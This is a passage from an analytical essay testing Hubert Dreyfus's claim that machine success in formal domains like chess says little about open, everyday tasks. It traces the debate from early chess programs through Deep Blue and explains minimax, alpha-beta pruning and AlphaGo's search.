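# How well the argument that formal domains are special has held up in AI, from chess to the present

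## What the argument says and how it can be tested

Sceptics about artificial intelligence (AI) who argue that formal domains are special believe that a machine's mastery of a task with fixed rules, such as chess, gives little or no reason to expect machines to cope with tasks that lack such rules, such as running a shop. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave the argument its best-known form in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, and in the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). People still use the argument, and *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*, an undated blog post from Constructing Modern Knowledge, describes the 1965 version as back in wide circulation.

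A sceptic would say that a program's victory over the best chess player in a town is not evidence that machines will soon manage the town's shops. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, and they settle which moves are legal, which facts count and what winning is. A shopkeeper has no complete list of what may matter, which could include a supplier going bankrupt, a wet August or a regular customer who wants credit. People can also disagree about whether a shop is succeeding, since it can make a good profit one month in ways that lose the goodwill it needs to survive the next year.

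### Formal, open and checkable tasks

A task is formal, or closed, when its legal moves, relevant facts and success condition are all fixed and explicit. It is open when what is relevant, what may happen and what counts as success have not been fixed in advance. *Hubert Dreyfus* (Brey, 2001), an overview of Dreyfus's work, gives the example of a driver who has locked the keys in the car at the supermarket. The driver may want to get the keys back, use the car or just get home quickly, and has to weigh these goals along the way. A wire hanger lying in the street becomes relevant only halfway through the search for a solution.

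A task is checkable, or verifiable, if a machine can grade the result quickly and reliably. People often confuse this property with formality, but a task can have either one without the other. Recognizing a tank in a photograph is checkable but not formal, because a computer can instantly grade a program's answers against a list of labels, though nobody can state exactly what makes a patch of grey dots a tank. Whether White can force a win from the opening position in chess is a formal question, because the rules determine the answer, but there are too many possible games to check them all.

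Chemistry is easy to misclassify because its answers can be definite but hard to check. A proposed route for synthesising a molecule either produces the compound or doesn't. To find out, though, a chemist has to buy the ingredients, run the steps, purify the product and measure it, which can take weeks for a single attempt. The time and expense matter because developers can train a system by trial and error only where something grades its attempts.

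A version of this idea is older than the present methods. Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), held that a computer cannot begin on a problem without some way of recognising a satisfactory solution. Dreyfus agreed, but used this requirement to argue against the field. He said that an artist invents both the problem and the standard of success while working, so no one can give the machine that standard beforehand. A reliable grade can also measure the wrong thing. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) retold a story, possibly a legend, about an army project to train a network to spot tanks in a forest. The network did well even on pictures held back from training, but then someone noticed that the tank pictures were taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, and that the network had learned to recognise shadows instead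 of tanks.

### Dreyfus's four kinds of activity

Dreyfus was writing against researchers who thought of intelligence as a single scale. In the 1950s, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote programs that proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles. Simon announced in 1957 that machines able to think, learn and create already existed, and he expected them to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". With their colleague J. C. Shaw, Newell and Simon listed proving theorems, discovering scientific laws, playing chess and understanding English prose as difficult problems of the same kind. Paul Armer of RAND made the assumption explicit by placing machines on a continuum of intelligence, and Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman added that nobody had produced evidence of an insurmountable hurdle along it.

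More than one school extrapolated in this way. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, a 1988 article by Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, quotes equally large claims from Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network called the perceptron and in 1959 credited it with original ideas. According to the brothers, critics told both schools that they had solved some easy problems but had given no reason to think their methods would extend to real-world complexity.

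Against the single scale, Dreyfus set a table of four kinds of activity, each with the sort of program he thought it allowed.

| Kind of activity | What marks it | Dreyfus's examples | Program he allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Meaning and situation play no part; innate, or learned by repetition | Word-by-word translation, mazes solved by trial and error, the game of naming a country that starts with the last letter of the previous one | Decision trees, list searches, templates |
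| Simple formal | Meanings are fully explicit; learned by rule | Tic-tac-toe, nim, theorems with a mechanical proof procedure, reading a typed page | Algorithms that compute the answer outright |
| Complex formal | Formal in principle, too large to work through in practice; learned by rule and practice | Chess, go, theorems with no mechanical procedure, complex patterns in noise | Search, trimmed by rules of thumb |
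| Nonformal | Depends on meaning and on a situation nobody has made explicit; learned from examples | Riddles, translating a language in its context of use, recognising distorted patterns, open-structured problems | None |

Dreyfus judged associationistic and simple formal activities programmable, complex formal ones partly so, and nonformal ones "totally intractable". He had been more pessimistic about complex formal activities in his 1965 paper. There he wrote that only two of the four kinds could be programmed, and that significant progress on the others would require a different sort of computer, whose only prototype was the human brain.

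For simple formal tasks, he could point to a comparison of two programs. Newell, Shaw and Simon's logic program, which searched by rules of thumb meant to resemble human reasoning, proved 38 of 52 chosen theorems. The logician Hao Wang's program used a mechanical procedure instead and proved all 52 in under five minutes.

Chess and go fit awkwardly in Dreyfus's table. He granted that a computer could in principle reproduce them. In practice, he thought, strong human players cope with the explosion of possible moves by seeing at a glance which areas of the board are promising or threatening, a nonformal ability. Programmers who tried to imitate it by adding rules would sooner or later get stuck, though he called how far they might get first an empirical question. He also warned readers against treating his table as a ranking by complexity. Nonformal activity was in his view no more complicated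 than chess but more primitive, as speech comes before mathematics in a child's development.

### Why he thought relevance could not be programmed

Dreyfus's reasons start from the question of which facts matter. The weight of the pieces can never bear on a chess move, though it may matter to someone manufacturing chess sets. Facts are relevant only to some purpose, so any fact may be relevant to something. Dreyfus allowed that a machine restricted to the racing form (age, jockey, past performance, competition) might bet on horses better than the average human handicapper. But it would miss other facts that could affect the race, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's recent quarrel with the owner. The philosopher Charles Taylor, commenting on the manuscript, added the example of a jockey whose mother had died the day before. A programmer can store the fact that people often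 do badly after a bereavement, but can't label it "useful for betting", because it is useful in an endless number of other settings too. If the machine examines every stored fact, it never finishes, and if it rules some out beforehand, it will sometimes miss the one that decides the race.

Dreyfus argued that the obvious remedy, having the machine identify the context first and then look up what matters in it, leads to a regress. Whether a knife matters, and how, depends on whether the setting is domestic, medical or violent. To recognise the setting, the machine has to pick out the significant features, but which features are significant depends on a wider setting, which it also has to recognise. Brey makes the same point with the word "hot". A rule that reads it as "peppery" when the text is about food fails on a sentence about a Mexican dish straight from the oven, so the rule needs a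 further rule about when to apply it, which needs another in turn.

Dreyfus considered two ways to stop the regress. Some objects might have the same meaning in every context, as a red spot always signals mating time to a stickleback, but he found no such objects in human life. Or the programmer might write out the whole hierarchy of contexts by hand, which would require making explicit everything a person takes for granted in being a person.

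On his account, people escape this problem because they are always in a situation, carried over from the moment before, rather than starting from bare facts. What stands out to them in that situation depends on what they are trying to do. Their purposes depend on their bodies and needs, and on how their culture has taught them to interpret both. A digital computer has neither a body nor needs, so it has nothing to determine its outermost context.

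This last step is the weakest. Brey, who is broadly sympathetic, finds it unclear whether Dreyfus meant that intelligence always requires a body or only requires one to develop, and notes that people who lose limbs or become paralysed can still reason abstractly. The regress is a better argument, but it applies only to machines that work by attaching explicit rules to separate facts. Human brains are physical systems and they find the relevant fact, so some mechanism ends the regress, and the argument does not rule out building such a mechanism. Dreyfus knew this, and wrote that the human way of being in a situation was unprogrammable in principle "using presently conceivable techniques".

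### Four claims in one

That qualification is easy to drop in quotation, and a good deal then changes. The general argument bundles together at least four claims:

- The no-evidence claim: success in formal domains should not change what we expect in open ones.
- The barrier claim: machines will not become competent in open domains, either in principle or by any method now in sight.
- The method claim: the technique that won the formal domain will not work in open ones, which need a different technique.
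- The gap claim: machines will be stronger, and stronger sooner, in formal or checkable domains than in open ones.

One of these claims can be false while another is true. If machines learn to run shops thirty years after they master chess, by an unrelated technique, the barrier claim is false and the method and gap claims are true. The no-evidence claim may also be true, since the chess program might have given no indication of what came later. Enthusiasts tend to overlook that a machine's eventual success in open domains does not by itself show that anybody was right to infer it from chess. Conversely, a formal success can be real evidence that open competence is coming even if that competence never arrives, just as dark clouds are evidence of rain even on a day that stays dry.

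The claims also need different tests. Competent performance at an open task refutes the barrier claim, at least for that task. Testing the method claim requires checking whether the techniques that succeeded at board games later worked in areas such as cooking or medicine, and how much they had to change. The gap claim can be tested by comparing when AI systems learned formal and open tasks, and how skilled they became at each.

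Dreyfus moved between these claims over time. His 1972 table supports the weaker form of the barrier claim, which is about the methods then in sight. Twenty years later he wrote that nobody had proved rule-based AI impossible, but that its failure showed the research programme had reached a dead end. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland likewise took him to accept that some artificial system might think, and to deny only that symbol manipulation alone would be enough. He was no more hopeful about neural networks, which were then coming back into fashion and seemed to him to be getting their "deserved chance to fail". He called reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, a small step in the right direction. He also made a method claim about its limits that was much more precise than anything in the 1972 table. In a game, he argued, the nature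 of the problem dictates the rule for giving rewards, but there is no such rule to write down for everyday human coping.

### The no-evidence claim as a number

Of the four, the no-evidence claim does most of the work when a sceptic waves a new result away, and probability theory allows an exact statement of it. Let H be the hypothesis that machines will become competent in some open domain by a given date, and let E be the news that a machine has won in a formal one. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs, gives:

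P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = P(H) / P(not H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the formal win if open competence is on its way (H), divided by its probability if open competence is not. If the no-evidence claim is right, the ratio is exactly 1, and someone who gave H a 20 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 4) would still give it 20 per cent after the win. A ratio of 1.2 would raise that to 23 per cent, and a ratio of 3 would raise it to 43 per cent.

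A likelihood ratio of exactly 1 is a demanding condition, because it requires the formal win to be just as likely whether or not general machine competence is near. That is plausible if the program won with tricks useful only for that game, but much less plausible if its method is general and the game was merely the first place anyone tried it. How the machine won therefore matters as much as the fact that it won, and the no-evidence claim depends partly on the method claim. The ratio can also be near 1 because the win was expected. Someone already certain that a computer would take the chess title learns nothing when it does, because they have already counted the evidence.

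Sceptics seldom mention that if a win is equally likely under both hypotheses, so is the absence of a win. It is therefore inconsistent to treat a machine's defeats at chess as a sign of deep trouble and its victories as irrelevant. In 1972 Dreyfus listed "the failure to produce a chess champion" among the ample evidence of trouble for the field, together with the failures in translation and theorem proving. He thought championship chess drew on nonformal abilities. Anyone who holds that view has to concede, when a program wins, either that machines can acquire those abilities or that championship chess doesn't require them.

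### Rules for keeping score

Scoring the argument fairly requires dated statements. Simon's 1957 forecasts are useful even where they were wrong, because they set a deadline. He predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be world chess champion (unless the rules barred it), would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would supply the form in which most psychological theories were stated. In 1972 the best chess program was, by Dreyfus's estimate, at most a class C amateur. The chess forecast was wrong about the date, but whether it was wrong about the outcome should be scored separately. Sceptics more often write "cannot" without giving a date. Such a claim can be refuted at any time but never confirmed, so it is fair to read it as limited by its own qualifications, such as "by presently conceivable techniques".

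The original wording of claims about chess programs matters because paraphrases exaggerate them. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon described their unfinished chess program as good in the opening. A year later the mathematician Norbert Wiener told a philosophy conference that chess machines could match the textbook replies in master games into the middle game, and another speaker there said that machines already played well. In October 1960 the program lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves. Dreyfus collected these quotations. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968), a draft rebuttal by an MIT colleague of Minsky's, addressed whether Simon had hidden the difficulties and whether he had implied that the chess prediction was nearly fulfilled. Sceptics' views need to be reported with the same care, since Dreyfus was scornful about chess programs but classed the game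 as reproducible in principle.

The argument is tested here by how well machines perform, regardless of what happens inside them. This standard is not unfair to the sceptics, because Dreyfus chose it too. He endorsed a test proposed in 1950 by the mathematician Alan Turing, which asks whether an interrogator exchanging typed messages can tell a machine from a person. Dreyfus wrote that philosophers might doubt that behaviour proves intelligence, but that the test was just what the field needed as a goal for builders and a criterion for critics.

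All of this applies to optimists too. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) is a precedent for treating both sides alike. It sorts predictions by type and then examines five famous cases, including the plan for the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field and Dreyfus's critique. Its case study of the critique, *AI prediction case study 2*, classifies it as non-expert judgement and philosophical argument. That classification describes the kind of forecaster Dreyfus was. Whether each of the four claims came true is a separate question, because a philosopher's claim can turn out to be more accurate than an engineer's.

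### The quarrel over goalposts

AI researchers have long complained that sceptics move the goalposts. A critic names something that would take real intelligence, and when a machine does it, the critic says it was only calculation. Sceptics usually answer that the goal was always general intelligence, that researchers chose chess as a stand-in for it, and that chess was a bad stand-in if a program can win without general intelligence. Dreyfus had to defend himself this way on television in 1997, after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion.

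The record supports sceptics who say that AI researchers were the ones who made chess a test. Turing suggested chess as one possible place to start and teaching a machine English as another, without claiming to know which was right, and Simon made winning the chess championship a ten-year milestone. But sceptics can give this answer only if they had not relied on chess themselves. A sceptic who earlier cited the weakness of chess programs as evidence can fairly drop the test afterwards, but has to admit to having misjudged what the game required.

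Optimists also shift their standards. The linguist and philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel complained that once AI researchers got a computer to do something a little, they assumed that only technical work remained, although the step from nothing to a little is far smaller than the step from a little to doing it well. Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy and thought Bar-Hillel was too generous. He argued that calling something a first step requires a reason to believe that more steps of the same kind lead to the goal. Deadlines also slipped. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation, but Dreyfus noted that by 1982 Minsky was calling it one of the hardest that science had ever undertaken.

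A charge of moving the goalposts is easiest to settle when the critic stated the criteria beforehand, as Dreyfus did. Armer had asked the sceptics for a milestone, a clearly defined task that only humans could do at the time but that machines might one day manage. In an endnote, Dreyfus offered the nonformal column of his table: riddles, translation that depends on context, the recognition of varied and distorted patterns, and everyday problems in which the solver must first work out what is relevant.

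## Chess: from early programs to Deep Blue

Dreyfus left chess off his list of milestones because his table classed it as a formal game, which a computer could in principle reproduce. But optimists and sceptics had made their clearest forecasts about chess. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, thirty years after the deadline Simon had set. Knowing how chess programs work helps in judging the forecasts, because much of the argument was about whether their method could ever be good enough.

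### How a chess program chooses a move

The possible continuations of a chess game form a game tree, which branches at each turn into the legal moves. Programmers measure its depth in half-moves, each a single move by one player. The philosopher Tim van Gelder (1997), in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, puts the typical number of legal moves at about 35. Looking ahead eight half-moves therefore means examining 35⁸ lines of play, or about 2.25 trillion. One estimate of the number of paths through the complete tree is 10¹²⁰.

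Since no machine can follow every line to the end of the game, the program stops at some depth and applies an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number. A simple one adds up the values of the pieces, with a queen worth nine pawns and a rook five, and makes small adjustments for factors such as the safety of the king. A positive number means the position is better for the program, and a negative one means it is better for the opponent.

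A procedure called minimax carries these numbers back to the present position. It assumes that each side will choose what is best for itself:

- At the depth limit, a position's value is whatever the evaluation function gives.
- Where the program is to move, the value is the highest among the positions it can move to.
- Where the opponent is to move, the value is the lowest among them.

Suppose that after move A the opponent's best reply leaves the program a pawn ahead (+1), while move B allows a reply that leaves it a bishop behind (−3). The program plays A, no matter how good B would be against a careless opponent.

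Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer with less work. If the program has already worked out that move A is worth +1, and the first reply it tries against move B gives −3, it can skip the other 34 replies, because the opponent can hold B to −3 or worse and so B can't beat A. The name comes from two bounds that the program updates as it searches. Alpha is the minimum score the program can already guarantee its own side, and beta is the maximum score the opponent can already hold it to.

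How much this saves depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. Ideally, it always tries the best move first. To prove that a position is worth at least a certain score, it then needs to try only one move at each of its own four turns, but every reply at each of the opponent's four turns. That makes 35⁴ lines, or about 1.5 million. Proving that the position is worth no more than that score takes another 1.5 million, with the roles reversed. The program therefore examines about 3 million lines instead of 2.25 trillion. At 200 million positions a second, the full search would take just over three hours and the ideally pruned one about a sixtieth of a second. Real programs fall between the two because they can't order the moves perfectly without already knowing which are best.

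Many early programs also used a shortcut called a "plausible move generator", which discarded moves that looked bad before searching them. Unlike alpha-beta, which skips only lines that cannot change the result, this shortcut could discard the winning move, the weakness that Dreyfus attacked.

### Forecasts and the case against the programs

In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proposed that a computer examine only the important variations, and he expected it to play a fairly strong game that way. By 1956 a group at Los Alamos had a program that played poor but legal chess on a reduced board, and a year later Alex Bernstein's program for an IBM computer played two "passable amateur games". Simon and Newell published their ten-year forecast in 1958, and a Russian cyberneticist thought it conservative. In 1968 Donald Michie, a leading British AI researcher, wrote that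 "today machines can play chess at championship level", which was false.

Strong players were much less impressed. Adriaan de Groot, a chess master who studied how other masters think, said in 1964 that he did not have much hope that the programs would improve substantially. Three years later another master, Eliot Hearst, saw no reason in the latest tournament results to revise that opinion.

Dreyfus based his 1972 argument partly on de Groot's research. De Groot had shown players a position for three to seven seconds and asked them to reproduce it. Grandmasters did so perfectly, and weaker players did worse. Dreyfus took this to support his view that masters see where to look before they start to calculate. He quoted a player who, while thinking aloud, began by noticing an undefended rook. Dreyfus argued that finding the rook by checking every piece in turn would have used up too many of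 the hundred or so positions that a human considers. He saw no evidence that people did this checking unconsciously, and asked why they would switch to doing it slowly and consciously if they already did it so well.

Chess programs lacked a human player's sense of where to look. Newell had once suggested that a machine should only rarely search for combinations that sacrifice the queen. Dreyfus replied that it should search for them when they are relevant, not just occasionally. He thought every existing rule of thumb either excluded moves that masters would find or let the search tree grow out of control. His main example was MacHack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, which in one difficult position calculated for fifteen minutes and considered 26,000 alternatives. It found an excellent move, but Dreyfus thought the number of alternatives showed that humans choose moves in a different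 way. By 1972 MacHack had lost every tournament game for two years. Dreyfus wrote that it seemed to have reached "a point of saturation", as he would expect given the limitations of digital computers.

MacHack had also beaten Dreyfus. Seymour Papert arranged the game and enjoyed describing it in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. A computing newsletter printed the moves beside a phrase from Dreyfus's 1965 paper, that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". Dreyfus objected that he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction. The full sentence supports him, since it begins with "still" and then says that the championship was supposedly only two years away. Papert asked whether Dreyfus would have written it if he had known that a strong program was about to appear.

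Papert's more serious objection was a dilemma. If Dreyfus did not consider MacHack a significant development, he was denying only that machines would be superhuman, and had no grounds for calling researchers deluded when they hoped for ordinary competence. If he did consider it significant, his way of finding the limits of computers had already misled him once. Papert also pointed out that people constantly miss good moves, so this defect is not specific to machines.

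He complained above all that Dreyfus ignored quantity, and wrote that Dreyfus's theory allowed for "no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". Even if the failures showed that chess was beyond the computers of the day, he argued, a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might manage it. This was the best prediction in the quarrel. MacHack considered 26,000 alternatives in fifteen minutes, or about 29 a second. Deep Blue considered 200 million a second, which made it roughly seven million times faster.

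Dreyfus was right that the tree of possible moves grows exponentially. If each position allows 35 moves, a machine seven million times faster can look only about four half-moves further ahead without pruning, and about nine further with ideal pruning. But he wrongly assumed that a few more half-moves would not be enough. From the 1970s, the leading programmers largely stopped trying to imitate how a master picks out a few moves to consider. Their programs instead searched nearly every move to a fixed depth, and grew stronger as computers grew faster.

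The Scottish chess master David Levy made the most successful sceptical forecast. In 1968 he bet Michie and the American AI researcher John McCarthy that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won in 1978 by defeating Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the time. His forecast applied only to those ten years and set no permanent limit on what machines could do. In 1989 he lost all four games of a match to Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue.

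Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. If he was right, a machine champion would be nearly conclusive evidence of general intelligence, which is the opposite of the no-evidence claim. He gave up the premise when machines came close to that level, telling the *New York Times* after Deep Blue's first match in 1996 that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't.

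### The matches against Kasparov

Garry Kasparov, the world champion, played IBM's Deep Blue in Philadelphia in February 1996 and won three games, lost one and drew two. An improved version beat him by 3.5 points to 2.5 in New York in May 1997. The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer, an American television news programme, reported the next day that Deep Blue's programmers had won a $100,000 prize, which Carnegie Mellon University had set up seventeen years earlier for the first computer to beat a world champion in a match.

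The score was close, and Kasparov's nerves affected the result. Frederic Friedel, his technical adviser, thought that he lost the match because of the second game. Kasparov resigned that game because he assumed that a computer playing so well must have calculated everything. None of the twenty or so grandmasters in the auditorium saw anything wrong with resigning. In the early hours of the morning, his team used a computer to find that he could have drawn. The match was tied before the sixth game, but he blundered early in that game and resigned after about an hour. He promised to tear the machine to pieces if it ever entered ordinary competition, but IBM retired it and there was no third match.

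Six games were too few to show that computers had become better than the best humans. Later programs showed this with much less hardware. In 2006 Deep Fritz, running on an ordinary personal computer, beat the then world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4 to 2.

### Dreyfus and Dennett on television

Friedel appeared with Dreyfus and Daniel Dennett, a Tufts University philosopher sympathetic to AI, on the same edition of The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer on 12 May 1997, the day after Kasparov's defeat. Dreyfus called the result a significant achievement in rapid calculation, but said it had "no significance at all" for whether computers would become intelligent in the world people live in. He said chess was isolated from the rest of life and, like arithmetic, could be completely formalised, so a fast enough machine could search enough possibilities to find a good move. Computers had "always behaved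 miserably" where relevance and meaning mattered, he said, and he saw no reason for the victory to change that. He added that everybody had known computers would eventually win at chess.

Dennett answered that sceptics, including Dreyfus, were now moving the goalposts. He said that Edgar Allan Poe had been certain 150 years earlier that no machine could play chess, and that Dreyfus had been certain of it only thirty years earlier. He found the idea that the informal world was special interesting, but thought people would have to wait and see. He argued that people use the word "intuition" when they don't know how something works, and that everyone would have been impressed by Deep Blue's intuition if nobody had known how it chose its moves.

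Dreyfus denied ever saying that computers couldn't play chess, and complained that the story had followed him for decades. He also rejected the idea that we call something intuition only because we don't yet know how it works. In his view, people understand that it is easier to move forward than backward, or that insults make them angry, by being what they are. They can state such things as facts, he said, but the facts depend on an understanding that nobody can spell out completely, and without it no fact would seem relevant.

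Friedel reported that Kasparov felt the machine was forming plans and trying to trick him. Kasparov would call the play intelligent if a curtain hid the player, and he thought it odd to stop calling it intelligent after finding a machine behind the curtain. Dennett agreed that performance was what mattered. Dreyfus accepted that too, but said that performance in a closed domain was no guide to performance in the everyday world.

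Dennett then conceded that chess programming was an offshoot of the most interesting work in AI, "largely for the reasons" Dreyfus had given. He also agreed that real intelligence needs a body, so he preferred Cog, a humanoid robot he was helping Rodney Brooks's group build at MIT. He asked Dreyfus to name a few tasks that would always be beyond Cog, and to promise not to complain afterwards about how it did them. With seconds left, Dreyfus named one, saying that Cog would not understand natural language if its programmers gave it symbols and rules. But he saw no reason why a computer that simulated the brain's neurons could not be intelligent.

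This answer limited the barrier claim to one kind of program and committed Dreyfus to nothing about the rest. It was also more open to brain-like machines than he had been five years earlier, when he expected neural networks to fail. He and Dennett hardly disagreed about Deep Blue itself. Dennett never argued that the victory made everyday competence more likely, only that Dreyfus was not justified in being sure such competence would not come. They later continued the debate in print in *Did Deep Blue's Win over Kasparov Prove That Artificial Intelligence Has Succeeded?* (Dennett and Dreyfus, 2005).

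### What Dreyfus had said before

Dennett's charge was inaccurate. Dreyfus wrote in 1972 that chess was "decidable in principle", and his remark about amateur chess had described existing programs. But the 1972 book doesn't support his own flattering summary on television, that everybody knew a computer would eventually win. In the book he described the class of activities that includes chess as "in principle reproducible but in fact intractable", and wrote that what Newell and Simon knew about master play "should be grounds for pessimism" about a mechanical chess master. He recommended pairing people with machines instead, since a player who picked out the interesting area and left the counting to a computer would be a formidable opponent.

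Dreyfus's 1965 paper holds up less well. Papert's quotations from it show that Dreyfus thought chess and go, among other activities, would have to wait for a nondigital computer. Deep Blue was digital, so this forecast was wrong, though he had softened it by 1972.

The difference affects the no-evidence claim, because Dreyfus could ignore the victory only if he had always expected it. Since he had doubted it, he had to at least lower his confidence in his method of finding the limits of computers. He observed how people do a task and inferred that a machine without the same abilities would get stuck. He may have been right about how masters think but wrong about what a program needs to beat them.

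### Was it only brute force?

Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, published a reply to the sceptics in the *New York Times* on 14 May. He began the longer version, *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997), by admitting a mistake. After the 1996 match, he had told his students that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best humans, but they did so a year later.

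He agreed that Deep Blue was not intelligent, because it was too narrow. It could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game it had just won. But he rejected the popular argument that it lacked intelligence because it searched "blindly". He wrote that any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into steps that are not intelligent, just as no single neuron is clever. When people told him that grandmasters do not examine 200 million sequences a second, he asked how they knew, since people are unaware of most of what goes on in their minds. He doubted that grandmasters search as Deep Blue did. He suggested that they might instead compare the position with 10,000 others they have studied, but that this too would look blind if a computer did it step by step.

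This is a good answer to Dreyfus's appeal to what players notice themselves doing, because introspection cannot show what the brain does before a promising move comes to mind. It does not resolve the question of breadth. McDermott foresaw no imminent breakthroughs and expected progress through many small improvements, so he did not treat the victory as a sign that general intelligence was close either.

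Van Gelder questioned the phrase "brute force" for a different reason. Even at almost 250 million moves a second, Deep Blue could not search to the end of the game, so it also needed a great deal of chess knowledge, which IBM's team had spent years putting into its software with a grandmaster's help. Dreyfus's explanation, that a fast machine can calculate chess because chess is formal, leaves out this knowledge. Go is just as formal, but go programs were still weak in 1997, partly because nobody could write a good formula for evaluating a go position.

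Van Gelder nonetheless thought the sceptics were right about the larger gap between formal intelligence and common sense. He said that Deep Blue's skill could not easily be adapted even to the weekly shopping. He thought researchers would most likely give machines common sense eventually, but that it "may well take centuries".

### What came of the technique

Deep Blue's combination of alpha-beta search and handwritten evaluation remained the basis of the strongest chess programs for another two decades. This method did not spread to open domains because it needs a complete list of legal moves, an exact rule for what each move does to the position, and a formula for distinguishing good positions from bad ones. A shopkeeper deciding whether to give a regular customer credit has none of these. IBM advertised other uses for the machine, such as traffic control and internet services, but those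 were uses for the general-purpose computer that ran the chess software and did not involve searching a game tree.

The method claim was correct for Deep Blue, and Dreyfus was close to right that its victory was no evidence about everyday competence. IBM's engineers had built the chips and the evaluation for one game, and could have done so just as well in a world where machines would never manage a shop, so the likelihood ratio was near 1. This conclusion depends on how Deep Blue won, not on chess being formal. It would have to be reconsidered for a program that taught itself to play, such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, which in 2017 learned chess from only the rules and games against itself.

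## Go, poker and video games

After Deep Blue's victory, many people who thought chess had been a poor test of intelligence proposed go instead. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Go is as formal as chess, but the programs of the 1990s played it badly. *Two Representative Computer Go Games* describes a game from August 1998 in which The Many Faces of Go, one of the best programs of the time, received a head start of 29 stones.

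### Why go seemed to need intuition

The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) appeared eleven weeks after Kasparov's defeat and described two obstacles to computer go. A go player has about 200 moves to choose from at each turn, against about 35 in chess. Even with pruning, a machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to look 14 half-moves ahead. The worse obstacle was that the machine would be unable to evaluate the positions it reached. Counting pieces gives a rough idea of who is winning at chess, but in go a single stone can decide whether a large group lives or dies. Experts learn to see this over years of play and struggle to express it as rules.

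David Fotland, who built about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic ideas into his program The Many Faces of Go, called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go". Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and go enthusiast, told the newspaper that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at the game, "maybe even longer". He thought a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program within a few months. According to the article, a computer champion would mean that artificial intelligence was starting to become as good as the real thing. Hofstadter had once made much the same claim about chess.

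Some people doubted that go required intuition. ChessBase's *Forget chess* (2002) quoted a description of the game as a possible "fruit fly for studying intuition", and replied that brute force would probably win first. Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief designer, also expected brute force to succeed. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he predicted a machine of world-champion strength within ten years, using Deep Blue's approach on hardware up to a million times faster. A machine did reach that strength within ten years, but it used a different method.

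DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, revealed its Go program AlphaGo in January 2016. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) said experts had expected such a program to be at least ten years away. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, had indeed predicted about ten years. But *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) found much more accurate forecasts. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in playing strength and predicted superhuman programs in four years, which was one year off. In 2015 Michael Bowling, a specialist in poker programs, predicted they would take five years at most.

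### How AlphaGo chooses a move

From 2006, go programs improved through Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many simulated games from the current position and concentrates on the moves that win most often. This avoids the need for a handwritten evaluation formula. Even so, top professionals could still give the best programs a three-stone start and win. AlphaGo added neural networks, which DeepMind trained in three stages, as course notes from the University of Alberta explain:

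1. A policy network learned to imitate people from about 30 million positions in 160,000 online games. It gives a probability to every move, and its first choice matched the human's 57 per cent of the time.
2. A copy of this network improved by self-play. Moves from games it won became more likely and moves from games it lost less likely, until it beat the original in 80 per cent of games.
3. A value network learned to estimate the chance of winning from a position. It trained on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, because an earlier attempt using many positions from the same games had led it to memorise them.

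During a game, AlphaGo uses both kinds of network to guide the tree search. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* explains the division of labour: the policy network limits how many moves the program considers, and the value network limits how far ahead it has to follow them. At each step of each simulation, the program picks the move with the highest score:

score = Q + k × P / (1 + N)

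Q is the average result of the simulations that have already tried the move, from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the probability that the policy network gave the move, known as its prior, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The multiplier k grows with the square root of the total number of simulations, so a neglected move eventually gets another chance. Suppose the program has run 100 simulations from a position, and k is 10:

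| Move | Q | P | N | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 90 | 10 × 0.60 / 91 = 0.07 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.20 | 9 | 10 × 0.20 / 10 = 0.20 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.01 | 1 | 10 × 0.01 / 2 = 0.05 | 0.45 |

Although A has the better average, the program tries B next because it has hardly explored B. If that simulation ends in a loss, B's average falls to 0.45 and its score to 0.63, so the program tries A next. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

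Dreyfus was right that handwritten rules would not give a go program a master's sense of where to look, since Fotland's 1,100 patterns never produced a strong player. But AlphaGo's policy network learned from examples where to look, and it ran on the kind of digital computer that Dreyfus thought inadequate for go in 1965.

### From Lee Sedol to AlphaZero

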